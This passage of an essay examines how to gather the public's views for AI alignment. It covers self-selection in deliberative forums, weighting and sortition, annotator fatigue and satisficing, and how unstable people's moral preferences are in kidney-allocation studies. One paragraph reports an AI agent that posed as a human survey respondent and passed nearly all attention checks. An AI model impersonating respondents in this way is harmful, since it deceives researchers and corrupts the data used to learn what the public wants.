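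*Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)* (Meng, 2018) shows that when some groups are less likely to respond, a larger survey can make people more confident in a wrong estimate. It examines a large survey taken around the 2016 American presidential election, in which Trump voters were very slightly less likely to report their choice. The correlation between responding and supporting Trump was only about −0.005. At that correlation, the answers of 2.3 million people, or 1 percent of eligible voters, estimate his support no better than a truly random sample of about 400.

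The calculation uses Meng's identity, which rewrites the formula above to give the error as ρ × √((1 − *f*) ÷ *f*) × σ, where ρ is the correlation between joining and the opinion, *f* is the share of the population that joins, and σ is the spread of opinion. In the example of the rule, *f* is 0.128 and σ is about 0.5, so a bias of 6.75 points corresponds to a correlation of only 0.05, which most researchers would dismiss. Yet a random sample of about 55 people would, on average, come as close to the truth as any number of volunteers recruited this way.

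Even very large exercises call for caution, because having many participants does not make them typical. Anthropic's 80,508 interviews came from Claude users who chose to reply. These users may differ from other Claude users, and even more from people who have never used a chatbot. The interviews can still show that a hope or fear exists and how people explain it, since one person is enough for that, but their percentages may not be accurate for Claude users in general or for the public.

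Organisers of these forums usually want their results to represent more than the views of those who cared enough to come. Chang and colleagues describe the 2023 results as "generalizable to the general population". A forum could instead claim to represent only those who came, since elections also count only the people who turn up and few of us think that makes them worthless. But an unrepresentative group may also lose the public's trust. *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* reports an experiment with 1,308 people on mini-publics, small groups of citizens who deliberate on behalf of everyone. Involving a mini-public made a decision seem more legitimate, but even minor biases in its membership cut that gain substantially, and larger ones could erase it.

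### Why people decline

The forums' reports count the people who stayed away without asking them why. Better evidence comes from citizens' assemblies, in which randomly invited members of the public meet to advise on policy. Jacquet (2017), in *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics*, interviewed people who had turned down places in three Belgian events. There were 34 of them, according to a 2023 post on the blog Equality by Lot. Jacquet found six kinds of reason:

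- They concentrated on private life, such as family and work.
- They did not feel capable of contributing to politics.
- They avoided public meetings.
- The dates clashed with something else.
- They felt alienated from politics.
- They thought the event would have no impact.

Thirty-four interviews cannot show how common each reason is, and people may give a stranger a polite excuse instead of the real reason. The list is still useful because only the fourth reason is clearly about scheduling, and a shorter event at a better time would do little to attract someone who dreads public speaking or expects the organisers to ignore the outcome.

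Several of these reasons should apply fairly strongly to AI. People who have never used a chatbot may well feel they have nothing to offer a discussion of one, and Collective Constitutional AI turned such people away. *Addressing Self-Exclusion in Upscaled Mini-Publics* (Ballangé, 2025) studied citizens' panels on the future of Europe and found that inequalities of education, gender and social background often grow when organisers scale such events up to whole regions or continents, especially if the subject is complex. An international forum on AI works at that scale and deals with a complex subject.

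The discussions can also be awkward. Democracy Technologies, a news site that observed the 2023 forum, describes a group discussing romance between people and chatbots. After a pause, the first speaker said they had no objection if users were informed, and the next found the whole idea creepy. Some people would enjoy that conversation, but others would understandably rather fill in a form.

Using AI to run the event can itself put people off. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany in February 2025 about discussions facilitated by either humans or AI. People were less willing to join the AI-facilitated discussions and expected them to be of lower quality, which the paper calls an "AI penalty". The penalty was smaller among people who saw benefits in AI. Automated moderation saves money and lets hundreds of groups meet at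 once, and Stanford's platform relies on it. But when the subject is AI, it may discourage people whose doubts the organisers need to hear, which would add to the covariance in the formula.

Meta and Stanford have tried to answer the complaint that nothing comes of these events. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, Meta will publish more about how it acts on the results, and the lab will hold calls with past participants to explain Meta's response. This is a good idea and may persuade some of them to come back. But the calls will not reach people who declined because they expected to be ignored, so the published record matters more for recruitment. It has to include decisions that changed in response to participants' views.

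### Correcting the sample

The usual remedy is to weight the answers by demographic group. YouGov used a method called raking, which repeatedly adjusts participants' weights until the sample matches the population on each chosen characteristic. In the example of the rule, the keen group makes up 62.5 percent of the volunteers but 40 percent of the population. Counting each keen volunteer as 0.64 of a person and each of the others as 1.6 corrects this, and estimated support falls to exactly 52 percent. Weighting also reduces precision, so an estimate from 1,280 people weighted this way is about as precise as one from 1,050 unweighted people.

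Weighting works so well in this example because the organiser can see who is keen, and because keen people who joined think like keen people who did not. If the organiser knew only people's ages, and keenness were equally common at every age, weighting would leave the estimate at 58.75 percent.

The 2023 forum is closer to this second case. YouGov weighted participants and controls separately by age, gender and education, and also by race in the United States. The German groups still differed on 13 proposals. Chatbot use is another possible source of bias. About 60 percent of participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot before the event, and American users were 20 to 30 percentage points more likely than non-users to support letting people use chatbots in any way they like. If users made up 60 percent of the sample but only 40 percent of the public, support for that proposal would come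 out four to six points too high, and weighting by age and gender might not remove the error. YouGov could also weight by chatbot use if it had a reliable figure for the whole population. Weighting is worth doing because it makes the participants resemble the public in a few respects, but it does not justify the report's inference that the results are weighted "and therefore" generalizable.

Payment addresses the problem earlier, by changing who comes. Goyal and colleagues note that participants in the Stanford forums receive reasonable compensation, yet most of the people invited in 2023 did not attend. Whether money reduces bias depends on whom it attracts. In the example, a payment that raises both groups' rates of joining by half, to 30 and 12 percent, gives a sample 50 percent larger with the same bias. If the payment instead raises the reluctant group's rate from 8 to 14 percent and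 the keen group's only from 20 to 22, the sample shows 55.3 percent, and roughly half the bias is gone. Help with childcare might do more than a larger fee for everyone, because it goes to people who would otherwise find it hardest to attend, though it won't do much to attract people who hate meetings.

Citizens' assemblies often choose their members by stratified lottery, which *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) describes as having two stages. The organisers first invite a random sample of the population, and the people who agree form a pool, which is typically very skewed. An algorithm then draws from this pool a panel that meets quotas for groups such as age bands or regions. According to *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025), Bailey Flanigan and colleagues developed an optimisation-based algorithm for the second stage in 2021, designed to meet the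 quotas while giving every volunteer as fair a chance of a seat as possible.

To fill 100 seats in the example, an organiser might send 1,250 invitations, 500 to keen people and 750 to others. That would produce 100 keen volunteers and 60 others. A panel that mirrors the population needs 40 keen people and 60 others, so the organiser would seat all 60 others and draw 40 of the keen volunteers by lottery. Each keen person invited would have a 20 percent chance of volunteering and, after volunteering, a 40 percent chance of being drawn. Their overall chance of a seat would be 8 percent, the same as for everyone else invited.

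*Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) estimates each person's probability of agreeing to take part. Its lottery then favours the volunteers who were least likely to agree, to even out the chances of selection across the population. In a test on a synthetic population built from real data, the method achieved fair overall chances.

For a deliberative poll, a lottery has an advantage over weighting because it ensures that enough rural people take part in the discussion, while weighting only makes their answers count for more afterwards. But in the example, 60 keen volunteers give their details and clear the date, then hear that they are not needed. Quotas also give people a reason to lie about themselves, since a keen volunteer who passed as reluctant would raise their chance of a seat from 40 percent to near certainty.

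A deeper problem, which weighting shares, is that nobody knows a stranger's probability of agreeing, so organisers have to estimate it from characteristics they can record. If age and education do not predict who dislikes chatbots, a lottery based on them cannot balance the panel on that dislike. The method also assumes that everyone has some chance of saying yes, and it cannot include people who would always refuse.

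Following up the people who refused is the only one of these remedies that measures the bias directly. In the example, 8,720 of the 10,000 people invited decline, and 51 percent of them support the rule. Suppose the organiser asks a random 400 of them for a yes or no on the rule, and all 400 answer. Combining their answers with the volunteers' gives 0.128 × 58.75 + 0.872 × 51 = 52 percent, with a margin of error of about four points. At a minute each, the follow-up takes less than seven hours of respondents' time. The 1,280 volunteers would each have given a weekend, and their answers alone would have put support too high, at 58.75 percent.

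Some of the 400 would refuse again, and they might be the ones who differ most. But the forum's control group suggests that people agree to a small request much more often than to a large one. Since these people have already said no, the organiser should ask only once and keep it to one or two questions. A second question, about why they declined, would help with planning the next event.

For a deliberative poll, a one-minute follow-up question to people who stayed away can correct only for differences in what people think before the event. The poll is meant to find out what people would think after hearing the arguments, and those who stayed away might also have changed their minds differently, for instance because they trust experts less. To check, an organiser could persuade a random few of them to attend, with generous payment and help with childcare, and see whether their opinions change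 in the same way as everyone else's.

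## How tiredness and inattention change answers

People who agree to take part and answer every question may still put very little thought into their answers, which is known as satisficing. The psychologist Jon Krosnick published the standard account of it in 1991. *Surely Shorter is Better?* (Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues, 2025) lists the three causes he identified: the difficulty of the task, the person's ability to do it, and their motivation to do it well. Someone who cares deeply about privacy may think hard about a badly worded rule about data, while a tired parent may hurry through a simple one.

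Satisficing can be mild or severe. In the mild form, people think about the question but stop early. For example, someone ranking four chatbot responses might put the first decent one at the top and barely look at the rest. In the severe form, people pick an answer that looks plausible without thinking about the question at all.

Tired or inattentive people take shortcuts, such as choosing the first reasonable option, agreeing with any statement they are shown, picking the middle of a scale, giving everything the same rating or saying they don't know. Some also learn to avoid extra work. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites survey research in which respondents gave false answers to reduce the burden of a survey. If labelling a response offensive brings up three more questions, annotators may label fewer responses offensive by the end of a session.

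### Which way the error goes

Suppose 70 percent of people support a rule against chatbots writing fake product reviews, and a fifth of participants answer without reading it. The four-fifths who read it contribute 0.8 × 70 = 56 percentage points of measured support. The rest of the measured support depends on which shortcut the other participants take.

| What the careless fifth do | Measured support |
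|---|---|
| Click at random | 56 + 10 = 66% |
| Always choose the first option, which is "support" | 56 + 20 = 76% |
| Always choose the first option, which is "oppose" | 56 + 0 = 56% |
| Say "don't know" | 56 ÷ 80 = 70% of those who take a side |

Measured support is (1 − *c*) × *t* + *c* × *s*, where *c* is the share of people who answer carelessly, *t* is true support and *s* is the share of careless people whose answers count as support. An organiser who knows only that a fifth of the answers are careless cannot tell whether the result is too high or too low.

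Showing "support" first to a random half of participants lowers the 76 percent to 66, because people who always choose the first option then split evenly. This adds no work and is worth doing, but it leaves an error of four points. It also doesn't correct for shortcuts that depend on content, since someone who always chooses the longest response will choose it wherever it appears.

Random clicking pulls every result towards 50 percent, so it distorts rare opinions most. If 2 percent of people want chatbots to help with forged documents, the measured figure will be 11.6 percent, nearly six times the true figure. If true support is 50 percent, random clicking causes no error.

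Careless agreement is more of a problem for a crowd constitution. If a fifth of participants agree with everything, a rule that 70 percent of the others support ends up with 76 percent support overall, and one that 55 percent of them support ends up with 64. The rules stay in the same order, but if the organiser adopts every rule that reaches 60 percent, the second is adopted only because some people agreed to it without reading it.

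Carelessness can also create false patterns in the answers. *Satisficing*, an early report on the theory, warns that careless answering can badly distort correlations. For example, two unrelated rules might each have 50 percent support. If a fifth of participants answer without reading, half agreeing with both rules and half disagreeing with both, support for each rule stays at 50 percent. But the answers now have a correlation of 0.2, as if people who like one rule tend to like the other. An organiser who estimates missing votes from the votes of similar people would then get some wrong.

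### Longer questionnaires

An ordinary survey can't easily show whether people get more careless as they go along, because the later questions differ from the earlier ones. Galesic and Bosnjak (2009), in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, solved this by putting blocks of questions in random order, so that each block came early for some people and late for others. When a block came late, people answered faster, wrote less and varied their answers less. The researchers also varied how long they told people the survey would take. According to Hanson and colleagues, 75 percent of those told ten minutes started it, compared with 62 percent of those told 30.

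*Data Quality in telephone surveys and the effect of questionnaire length*, by Roberts and Eva, also reports lower-quality answers to later questions. The data came from interviews of about 30, 45 or 60 minutes in Germany, Hungary, Poland and Switzerland.

Hanson and colleagues found no such effect when they compared a long questionnaire with a longer one. They wrote to 4,000 Austrian households, inviting half to take a 35-minute version of the European Social Survey and half to take a 50-minute version. Of the 121 questions everyone was asked, people skipped an average of 3.2 in the shorter version and 3.4 in the longer. Both versions ended with 21 questions about personal values, where tiredness should have shown, but people who took the longer version varied their answers just as much as those who took the shorter one.

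The best evidence that people can keep answering many questions in a row comes from six experiments that political scientists ran in 2015, with more than 6,500 participants. Participants chose between two imaginary candidates for US president, 30 times in a row. The researchers assigned the candidates' characteristics at random so that they could measure how much each one affected people's choices. Among the 4,921 participants from Amazon's crowdwork site, a candidate's party changed the chance of being chosen by 26.3 percentage points in the first pair, 23.8 in the second and 23.3 in the thirtieth. For education, the figures were 18.6, 15.2 and 14.0.

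People who don't read the profiles can't be influenced by them, so the measured effects shrink in proportion to the share of people who aren't reading. From the second pair of profiles to the thirtieth, the effect of party fell by 2 percent and the effect of education by 8 percent. Drops this small could be due to chance, but they would also occur if 2 to 8 percent of people had stopped reading. If tired participants had instead started to choose by party alone, the effect of party would have grown.

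The results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the researchers measured different things. People speed up when they get bored, but also when they learn how a task works. A shorter answer to an open question usually loses information, while a faster vote may be as good as a slow one. The candidate experiments tested whether choices still depended on the content, which is closer to what an AI developer needs to know.

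The tasks also differed in how difficult they were and how motivated people were to do them. A table listed the candidates' characteristics, most Americans have views about presidents, and many of the participants had a lot of practice with surveys. The Austrian households received €5 with their first letter and a voucher for €10 or €25 at the end, which may have kept them interested. If attention fades in the first 20 minutes, comparing 35 minutes with 50 would miss it.

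The paper on the candidate experiments warned that people might tire sooner if they had to judge complex policy proposals. Ranking four long chatbot responses about assisted dying is probably closer to judging such proposals than to choosing a president from a table.

### Annotators at work

There is less direct evidence about AI data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book about the training method, lists the effect of repetitive labelling on people's preferences as an open question.

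*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed record of a long labelling job. Three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative or neutral. After a short training round, they worked through seven batches of 500 between March and May. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random labelling would produce, their agreement fell from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the last. Meanwhile, two of the three gave longer and longer runs of the same label, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as working on autopilot.

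Tiredness is a plausible explanation, but three annotators are too few to establish it, and the runs of identical labels are weaker evidence than they seem. The average run grew from 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 near the end. In the final dataset, 15 percent of tweets are positive, 42 percent negative and 43 percent neutral. In random order, labels in those proportions would have an average run of 1.6. The later runs were only slightly longer than an attentive person might produce, and a batch with an unusual number of neutral tweets could account for some of the difference.

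Abdulmumin and colleagues found that the timing of students' labels predicted agreement better than anything else they examined. When all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of each other, agreement was 98. When more than a day passed between the first label and the last, it was 65. The average gap was less than a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the seventh, which ran into the end of the semester. The researchers suggest that people who work at the same moment have similar energy and apply similar standards. The software hid the students' labels from one another, but those working at the same time may have sat together and discussed them. If so, part of the fall in agreement came from working alone.

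In another small study, judgements stayed steady within a sitting. Two annotators in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) judged whether passages from research papers were annoying. One annotator called passages annoying at a steady rate after the first fifth of the work. The other's rate jumped between two batches done on different days but was steady within each.

Larger studies have examined preference ranking itself, but in much shorter sessions. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) paid 300 people $3 each to compare ten pairs of chatbot responses. Software blurred all text except the part under the mouse pointer, so the researchers could see what each person read. People often stopped before the end of a response, skipping about 22 words of the one they rejected and 16 of the one they chose. They did not favor whichever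 response came first.

Stopping early is the mild form of satisficing, and it is often sensible. A teacher can usually tell that an essay is poor before the last page. But readers who stop early miss errors at the end, such as a wrong dose in the last line of otherwise sound advice about a medicine. In a pilot, some participants complained that the blur slowed them down and others said it helped them concentrate, so it may have made people skip more or less than usual. Ten pairs are too few to tire most people, so the study measured how people read when they are fresh.

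In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people would notice if a website changed their choice. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs of responses. After four of these comparisons, the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and asked them to justify it. In 91 percent of these 200 swaps, participants did not object. One person chose an answer that connected the name Lucifer with the planet Venus, then praised the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, as "specific and accurate".

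People probably noticed more often than the 91 percent figure suggests. Nine of those who never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, and may have taken it for a website fault. Wu concludes that people construct their preferences during the task instead of recalling them, but inattention could produce a similar result. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56 percent of pairs, when chance would give 50 percent, which suggests that the pairs were very close, that people were hurrying, or both.

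Tiredness would do more damage if it pushed everyone in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that annotators under prolonged strain might come to favour responses that validate feelings strongly and immediately. Collecting more rankings would average out most random effects of strain, but it would not correct a shift shared by many annotators under the same strain, just as adding participants would not help if a fifth of them always chose the first option.

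This is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a test but offer no data, and they point out that most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content. One such worker, interviewed for *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), could "just keep going" with other tasks but had to leave the computer about every 30 minutes when labelling hate speech. A developer could test the idea by giving regular breaks to randomly chosen annotators and comparing their rankings with everyone else's.

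### Making a hard task easier to think about

Besides shortening a task, survey designers can reduce satisficing by removing effort that has nothing to do with the question. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Organize, Then Vote*, tried this with a quadratic survey, which gives each person a budget of credits to spend on votes for or against a set of options. Casting *n* votes on an option costs *n*² credits, so someone with 100 credits could cast ten votes on one option or five on each of four.

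In quadratic voting, each extra vote for the same option uses more credits than the last. This encourages people to show how strongly they feel, but they also have to manage a budget while comparing the options. That work grows with the number of options, and real votes have had many. The Colorado House of Representatives used quadratic voting on 107 bills in 2019.

Cheng and colleagues invited 41 people to a laboratory to divide credits among either six or 24 public causes. Some used an ordinary list. Others first sorted the causes into those they felt positive, neutral or negative about, then voted on the sorted list. People who sorted first spent more time on each option and moved up and down the list less while voting. Interviews suggested they put less effort into operating the survey and more into thinking about the causes.

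The researchers conclude that sorting encouraged deeper engagement and may reduce satisficing. The extra time people spent does not confirm this, because a confusing screen also slows people down. Each of the four groups also had only about ten people. The design requires few enough resources to be worth trying. A stronger test would check whether votes cast after sorting better match what people do with their own money.

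### Answers from a language model

Participants who want to save effort can now ask a chatbot to answer for them. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) had crowdworkers summarise medical abstracts. They used keystrokes and a classifier for machine-written text to estimate that 33 to 46 percent of the workers used a language model. The sample was a few dozen people, but Veselovsky and colleagues later estimated a rate of around 30 percent for a similar task. Asking people not to use a model, or making it harder to copy and paste, reduced that rate by about half.

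These were writing tasks, where a chatbot saves the most effort. Using one could save several minutes for someone who has to describe their values in a few sentences, as PRISM's participants did, but it wouldn't help someone voting on one-line rules.

Software can also take the whole survey for someone, and it does not get tired. Sean Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that posed as a survey respondent and passed 99.8 percent of standard attention checks. His experiment shows how easily someone could do this, but it did not measure how many people do. Anyone paid per survey has an obvious reason to try it.

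When participants use a chatbot to answer, most surveys have a fraud problem. Value elicitation also becomes circular, because a company that asks the public how its chatbot should behave may get back the opinions of its own chatbot, or a competitor's. These answers will also tend to share the same errors, because many people will be using the same few models. In the example of the rule, if a fifth of participants use a model that always supports it, measured support is 76 percent, the same as if that fifth always chose the first option.

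An answer with a chatbot's phrasing can still be thoughtful. A participant who thinks in Portuguese might write down an opinion and ask a chatbot to put it into good English. Rejecting such answers would lose sincere views, most often from people who find the survey's language difficult. Organisers could avoid much of this by letting people answer in their own language and translating the answers themselves.

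### Catching careless answers

Researchers commonly check for carelessness after collecting answers and remove the ones they distrust. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use what they remember about a user, excluded 151 of 972 judgements, or 16 percent. The reasons were incomplete pairs, failed attention checks and "other abnormal annotator behaviors". The paper doesn't give a count for each reason, so readers can't tell how much of the 16 percent was carelessness.

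An attention check is a question with only one acceptable answer, such as an instruction to choose "strongly disagree". It catches people who aren't reading, but it can also catch someone who misreads one sentence in 40 minutes of otherwise careful work, or who is reading in a second language. Using several checks and allowing one mistake is fairer, but it makes the task longer.

The evidence that fast answers are bad answers is weak. In the Setswana study, students worked just as fast on tweets they agreed about as on tweets they disagreed about. De Langis and colleagues found that pairs of annotators who disagreed had read slightly more slowly than pairs who agreed, at 338 milliseconds a word against 315. Removing the fastest tenth of participants would therefore remove practised readers as well as people who were clicking through. A limit on very slow answers would also exclude poor readers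 and people who were interrupted. It is more defensible to exclude only answers from people who could not have read the text. De Langis and colleagues dropped comparisons in which the person had looked at less than a tenth of the words, which removed 1.9 percent of them.

Organisers can also repeat a question later in the task without saying so. The two annotators who judged research papers saw 80 passages twice. One gave the same label both times to 61 of them, and the other to 67. Both were making a real effort, so some inconsistency is normal when a passage is borderline.

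This makes it hard to choose a pass mark. Suppose a survey repeats ten yes-or-no questions and excludes anyone who gives the same answer both times to fewer than eight. About 95 percent of people who click at random will fail, but so will about 32 percent of careful people who each have an 80 percent chance of repeating an answer. Someone who says "yes" to everything will get a perfect score.

Whether runs of identical answers are good evidence of carelessness depends on the task. *SIPO* (2025), a paper on image generators, describes discarding responses from annotators who chose the same side in almost every comparison. The software had randomly placed each model on the left or right, so a sincere annotator would be very unlikely to do this. Over 20 comparisons, the chance of choosing the same side every time is about two in a million.

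Uniform answers are a weaker sign of inattention in votes on rules, because most of the rules may be good. If careful participants each have a 90 percent chance of agreeing with any given rule, about 4 percent of them will agree with all 30. An organiser who excluded them would lose the people most satisfied with the list. Hanson and colleagues avoided this problem by looking for uniform answers only in the questions about personal values, which cover such different outlooks that few people would sincerely give the same answer to all of them. A crowd constitution could include a few pairs of opposite rules to help detect inattention, since a careful person is unlikely to agree with both rules in a pair.

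Asking for reasons is less reliable than it sounds. Wu's participants wrote justifications for choices they had never made, and these were about as long and took about as much time to write as justifications for their real choices.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 participants click at random when asked about the earlier rule with 70 percent support. A screening check catches 120 of them but also excludes 40 of the 800 careful people. If those 40 are typical of the careful group, screening raises measured support from 66 to 68.1 percent, closer to the true 70 percent.

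Now suppose that all 40 come from a group of 100 slow readers, of whom 35 percent support the rule, compared with 75 percent of the other careful participants. Measured support is now 69.8 percent, which is almost exactly right, but only because losing people who mostly opposed the rule happens to offset the remaining random clicks. The check has excluded two-fifths of the slow readers, and nobody could tell from the overall figure. An organiser could reveal this by comparing the age, education and first language of the people excluded with those of the people kept, and by publishing the result with and without the exclusions.

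## What happens when people are asked again

Response instability is how often a person answers the same question differently when asked again. Even a careful person may prefer one chatbot response on Monday and another on Thursday. An organiser has to ask the same question more than once to measure this instability.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured whether people's answers change by asking them, over several sessions, which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The question has no correct answer to look up, and researchers have already proposed building the public's moral preferences into the software that helps allocate organs.

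### Sixty pairs of patients, up to five times

Keswani and colleagues recruited people through the survey company Qualtrics and invited them to five sessions, held about 45 hours apart on average. Each session had 60 comparisons between two kidney patients. Every patient was described by eight features: dependent children, years of life the transplant would add, years on the waiting list, expected working hours after the transplant, drinks per day before diagnosis, past violent crimes, obesity level and chance of rejecting the kidney. A session took about 22 minutes, or 22 seconds per comparison. At $12 an hour, that comes to about $4.40 a session and $22 for all five.

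Six cases appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the position of the patients so that people would not recognise the repeats. They designed two of the six to be fairly easy, with one feature favouring one patient and seven favouring the other. In the two hardest, the features split four against four. In one of these, Patient A has waited longer, would work more hours, has no violent crimes while B has two, and is a normal weight while B is underweight. Patient B has four children while A has two, would gain 15 years of life instead of ten, did not drink, and is slightly less likely to reject the kidney.

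Of the 1,410 people who began, 1,227 passed the attention checks. Of those, 404 completed at least three sessions, 318 at least four, and 132 all five. The results cover only the 404 who completed at least three. If the other 823 each completed one session, they spent about 300 hours on sessions that the analysis did not use.

On average, people departed from their own usual answer to a repeated case 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often on the hard cases. Two answers from the same person to the same case differ more often than that. Someone who departs from their usual answer 20 percent of the time will give different answers on two occasions 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8).

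Someone who tossed a coin each time would still choose one patient more often than the other by luck. Over six showings of a case, they would depart from this "usual" answer about 34 percent of the time, not 50. On the least stable case, the average participant did so 20 percent of the time, which is more than halfway from perfect consistency to tossing a coin.

### The same pattern in a smaller study

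*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two smaller, earlier experiments by several of the same researchers. They asked people on Prolific to compare kidney patients in ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 comparisons per session. The first experiment described patients by four features and recruited 30 people, of whom 19 answered enough to be included. The second used five features and included 52 of its 82 recruits.

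In both experiments, people repeated their earlier answer about 99 percent of the time when nearly everyone agreed on which patient should get the kidney. On controversial cases, Boerstler and colleagues found that people changed their answers around 10 to 18 percent of the time. In the second experiment, 47 of the 52 people changed at least one answer to a repeated case.

People changed their answers when their other choices suggested that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority. This is awkward for anyone training a model, because these close cases reveal the most about where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other. The number of features that differed between the patients did not explain the changes. In one case, the patients differed on all five features and people still gave the same answer 99 percent of the time, because most of the features favored the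 same patient.

There is less evidence about chatbot responses, but judgements of them look at least as unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people judged 75 pairs of responses again after three days and preferred the same one 68 percent of the time. The other 32 percent matches the rate of clashing answers calculated above for the least stable kidney case, although here it may include people who only moved to "about the same". Strong preferences held 74 percent of the time and slight ones 59 percent. The researchers therefore tested their models only on strong preferences, which left 291 of the 821 judgements they had kept.

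In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people in the PRISM data who had scored the same response to the same prompt more than once. One person gave a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as "non-attitudes", meaning the person probably had no opinion to report, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. These cases cannot show how common instability is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. PRISM's participants scored responses side by side, so the same greeting may have earned 100 beside poor alternatives and 50 beside better ones.

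Some judgements barely change when people repeat them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, and no repeated rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. People can check similarity by rereading the responses, but rereading does not settle a value judgement such as whether ten years on a waiting list should outweigh having two children.

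### Steadier people used fewer features

To learn how people were deciding, Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session and estimated how much each feature contributed. They summarised these estimates as entropy, which indicates how many features a person appears to weigh, and how evenly. Someone who considers only the years of life gained has an entropy of 0. Weighing two features equally gives 0.69, and weighing all eight equally gives 2.08.

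The researchers split the 404 people at the median in two ways, by how often each person repeated their answers and by how well the models fitted to that person's different sessions agreed with each other.

| Answers to repeated cases | Models from different sessions | People | Features their choices appeared to weigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier | Similar | 147 | Few at the start, and fewer over time |
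| Steadier | Different | 49 | More at the start, then fewer over time |
| Less steady | Similar | 55 | Many throughout |
| Less steady | Different | 153 | The most, throughout |

People in both steadier groups came to rely more on whichever feature already mattered most to them, which makes it easier to answer consistently. In the hard case above, someone who considers only years of life gained will choose Patient B every time. Someone who weighs all eight features has four reasons on each side, so a small change in how much the violent crimes bother them can reverse their answer.

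High entropy can come from random choices as well as careful thought. If someone chose at random, the fitted model would pick up small accidental patterns across many features, and the person would seem to be weighing them all. The 153 people in the least steady group may include both people who deliberated over every patient and people who clicked at random. The group answered faster than the 55 people whose models stayed similar, which fits either quick judgement or less care.

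Attrition may also have affected the grouping. The score for similar models adds up the agreement between each session and the next, so it has four terms for someone who completed five sessions and two for someone who completed three. The paper describes no adjustment for this, and some people may have been placed in a "different" group because they left early. Attrition is unlikely to explain most of the pattern, because people with similar models also tended to repeat their answers (a correlation of 0.65), and repetition was measured as a proportion, which doesn't automatically rise with the number of sessions.

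The least steady people were also the hardest to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on each person's choices and tested it on choices left out of training. It made 16 more mistakes per 100 predictions for the least steady group than for the steadiest. With a language model trained on everyone's choices together, the gap was only 5 per 100, but that model made more mistakes for every group than the small networks did.

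Part of the 0.16 gap would remain no matter how good the model was. If someone departs from their usual answer 20 percent of the time, a model that always predicts the usual answer will be wrong 20 percent of the time. People who left early also supplied less training data, but this does not fully explain the gap. When the researchers trained on a single session, which gave everyone about the same amount of data, the least steady group still had the higher error rate. In most of these tests, that group's errors also increased with the number of comparisons since training.

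### Tiredness or a clearer view

Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations for why the steadier people simplified. They may have grown tired and begun looking only at the feature they cared about most, a form of satisficing. If so, a developer should give more weight to their early answers, given when they were still considering every feature. Or they may have been working out what they thought. Few people start with a view on how many years of life outweigh a criminal record, and after 100 comparisons they may have decided that years of life should be the deciding factor. In that case, the later answers deserve more weight.

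The choice of which answers to train on affects who gets the kidney. Suppose a woman begins by weighing both the years of life a patient would gain and the patient's violent crimes, but by the fifth session considers only years of life. One patient would gain 10 years and has no convictions, while another would gain 11 and has two. A model trained on her early answers may choose the first patient, and one trained on her late answers will choose the second. Averaging the two sets of answers could produce a rule she never used.

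There is some evidence that people were forming preferences. Sessions were about two days apart, long enough to recover from the fatigue of 22 minutes of comparisons, though people may still have been bored with the task. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which reviews research on changing preferences, reports that making a choice changes people's preferences mostly when those preferences start out weak or uncertain. Most people's views about kidney allocation are probably weak or uncertain.

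In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence from interviews with 20 people about who should get a kidney. They used two cases on which Boerstler's participants had often changed their answers. Four of the 20 changed an opinion during the conversation, and six expressed uncertainty. Several ignored a feature when the patients differed only slightly on it, so considering fewer features can be a deliberate way of handling a complicated choice.

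In Boerstler's second experiment, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. On one controversial case, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. This suggests that people weren't simply rushing when they changed their answers. But it is weaker evidence about the people who simplified, because they changed their answers least.

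The best evidence for tiredness comes from people who completed all five sessions and then rated how much each feature had influenced them. In the steadier groups, these ratings differed most from the fitted models, probably because people called several features important while their choices depended on very few. A tired person might well still believe that the waiting list matters but no longer read that line. However, the difference between groups was only just significant, and it disappeared when people ranked the features instead of rating them.

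Neither explanation covers everyone. Boerstler and colleagues point out that a person may be indifferent between two patients, and choose one today and the other tomorrow without changing their mind. The study gave people no way to record this. A "no preference" button would have let them do so, although some people would have used it to avoid thinking.

### What choices cannot show

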